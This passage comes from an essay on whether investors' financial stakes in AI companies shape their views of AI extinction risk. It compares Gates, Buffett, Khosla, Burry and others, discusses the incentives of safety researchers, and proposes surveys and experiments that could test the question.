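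Buffett also said that he knew very little about AI. He is more independent than Khosla or Jensen because he doesn't have a large stake in it, but he is less informed. This combination is probably common, because people who learn a great deal about a profitable technology tend to invest in it or work for a company that makes it.

### Bill Gates on what the industry won't say

Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. In August 2026 he published an essay on the dangers of AI, calling for new taxes and bans. He told the New York Times that people who understood the technology were "very worried" in private but kept quiet in public because speaking openly would make it harder to raise "the next trillion dollars" (Weise, *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*).

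Burry and Gates both think the need for money affects what AI companies say about danger, but Burry thinks alarming talk attracts investors and Gates thinks it drives them away. They could both be partly right, since a vague remark about AI's immense power might impress an investor who would be put off by a detailed account of how it could kill people.

By the end of September, Gates had told NBC that it was great to see the industry "almost against their interest, admitting these things", as quoted in Townhall's *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (2026). Since Gates's August interview, Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace. They did so while their companies still needed enormous sums, so fear of losing investors was not enough to keep them quiet.

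He told NBC that AI could "drive events that cause a billion deaths", though he thought it would be hard to kill everyone. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near".

Bill Gates's main fear is misuse. He told CNN that AI getting out of control wasn't "the real danger right now" and that any big impact from it was "years away". According to International Business Times' *Gates Warns That AI Cyberattacks Will Bring "a Lot of Negative Surprises"*, he expected trouble over the next year from criminals using the newest models without safeguards, mainly for cyberattacks and extortion. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he still listed loss of control among his concerns and said people had to deal with all of them.

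Khosla and Gates both rank misuse above loss of control, but Khosla wants America to race and Gates wants new restrictions. This ranking may even make restrictions more urgent, because criminals can misuse models that already exist.

Gates also has a reason to want AI to spread, because his foundation has pledged at least $1 billion for AI tools in poorer countries. He conceded to Weise that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and Microsoft's history of abusing its monopoly. She also notes that he was returning to public life after a scandal over his dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Critics could question the motives of both Gates and Andreessen by arguing that Gates needed a noble cause and Andreessen needs light regulation.

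### Comparing the stakes with the views

| Investor | Financial position | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Stakes in many AI start-ups | AI cannot decide to turn on people |
| Khosla | Early investor in OpenAI | Real, but much smaller than the danger from China |
| Thiel | AI investments; co-founder of Palantir | Real, but a world government would be worse |
| Burry | Bets against AI shares | Exaggerated by companies that profit from fear |
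| Jensen | Early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic | AI could wipe out humanity |
| Tallinn | Early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic | AI could wipe out humanity |
| Gates | Microsoft fortune | AI could kill a billion people, most urgently through misuse |
| Buffett | No large direct bet on AI | Comparable to the atomic bomb |

Khosla, Jensen and Tallinn all invested early in leading AI companies, but they disagree about the danger. Burry and Andreessen have opposite financial interests, but both reject the alarm about AI. Burry opposes a slowdown even though it would probably push AI shares down, which would make him money.

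His bet fits better with his claim that current AI is weak, since he would profit if other investors came to believe it. One can find a financial motive for almost any opinion this way, so anyone who wants to explain people's views by their interests should say in advance which views they expect from each person's holdings.

These eight people disprove the claim that everyone who owns AI shares plays down the danger. They can't rule out a weaker tendency among shareholders, because they are famous for speaking out and may differ from the thousands of investors who haven't.

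### Whether the money or the belief came first

Even if most owners of AI shares were unworried, their shares might not be the reason, because people who already expect AI to do a lot of good are more likely to invest in it. In January 2012, seven years before his firm invested in OpenAI, Khosla published an essay predicting that computers would take over most of what doctors do. Tallinn became worried in 2009, after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, and invested in Anthropic 12 years later.

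Thiel's change of mind is harder to explain by his investments. He was once a major donor to the organisation now called MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but he now counts Yudkowsky among the Antichrist's legionnaires. He had money in AI companies before and after he changed his mind.

Having a stake can change what people sincerely believe, though. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the injured rider, and the other played the driver he was suing. Both were asked to guess how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Students playing the rider guessed about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver, although they had read the same papers. In a later version, the gap was much smaller when students learned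 their role only after reading the papers.

This result is relevant to Khosla because much of the evidence on loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack, has appeared since he invested in OpenAI. He was optimistic about AI before he invested, but he has had to judge this newer evidence while owning a stake in the company.

The timing of his most dismissive remarks also suggests that his stake influenced them. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and most of the staff threatened to leave, which put Khosla's investment in danger. He published his attack on the board that month and compared killer AI to an asteroid in December. His stake may have made him blunter, but he had already argued in May against a slowdown. He has since become less dismissive while OpenAI has become far more valuable, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if his view simply followed the size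 of his stake.

None of this makes Khosla wrong, any more than Anthropic's share sale makes Amodei's warning false.

### What safety specialists stand to lose

Safety specialists have financial interests too. The head of an organisation devoted to preventing an AI disaster might have to close it if she decided the danger was tiny. She may also depend on grants from donors like Tallinn, who are already worried and may be less willing to fund a sceptic.

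But some specialists could earn more if they worried less about AI. AI companies usually pay people far more to build models than non-profits can pay them to study the danger. A specialist at a non-profit who stopped worrying could double or triple her salary by changing jobs. She might still find it hard to change her mind, because she could lose friends, professional standing and the sense that her work matters.

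Employees of AI companies typically receive part of their pay in shares, so a slowdown could cost them money. That makes warnings from people like Evan Hubinger harder to explain by greed, although employees of a leading company might gain if a slowdown kept its rivals behind. UCL found that university and industry researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk, which suggests that employers don't have a large effect on researchers' worries.

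### How to test the explanation

A fair test would put AI Impacts' questions to a large random sample of investors, including venture capitalists, hedge fund managers and people who own no AI shares. The investors would also report how much of their wealth depends on how AI companies perform. The survey would have to be anonymous because, if Gates is right, people say different things in private than in public.

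Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares people's views on extinction from AI with what they own. The Bank of America and World Economic Forum surveys don't. Suppose 51% of investors without AI shares put the risk at 10% or more, the same proportion as in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, but only 41% of those with AI shares did. A survey would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

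A survey could compare investors who own AI shares with investors who don't. If both groups gave similar answers and saw much less danger than AI researchers do, owning AI shares could not explain the gap between investors and researchers. A better explanation might be that optimists tend to become investors. If owners saw less danger than other investors, the survey would have to follow the same people for several years to see whether their answers changed only after they bought or sold AI shares. Such changes would be better evidence that money affects beliefs.

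An experiment could test this more directly. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to trade. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, though this seems to be partly because trading taught them about the economic costs of conflict. Researchers could similarly give a random half of their participants a few hundred dollars' worth of AI shares, then ask everyone some months later how dangerous they think AI is. A lower estimate among the new shareholders would show that even a small stake can make AI seem safer. If there were no difference, a stake worth billions might still have an effect.
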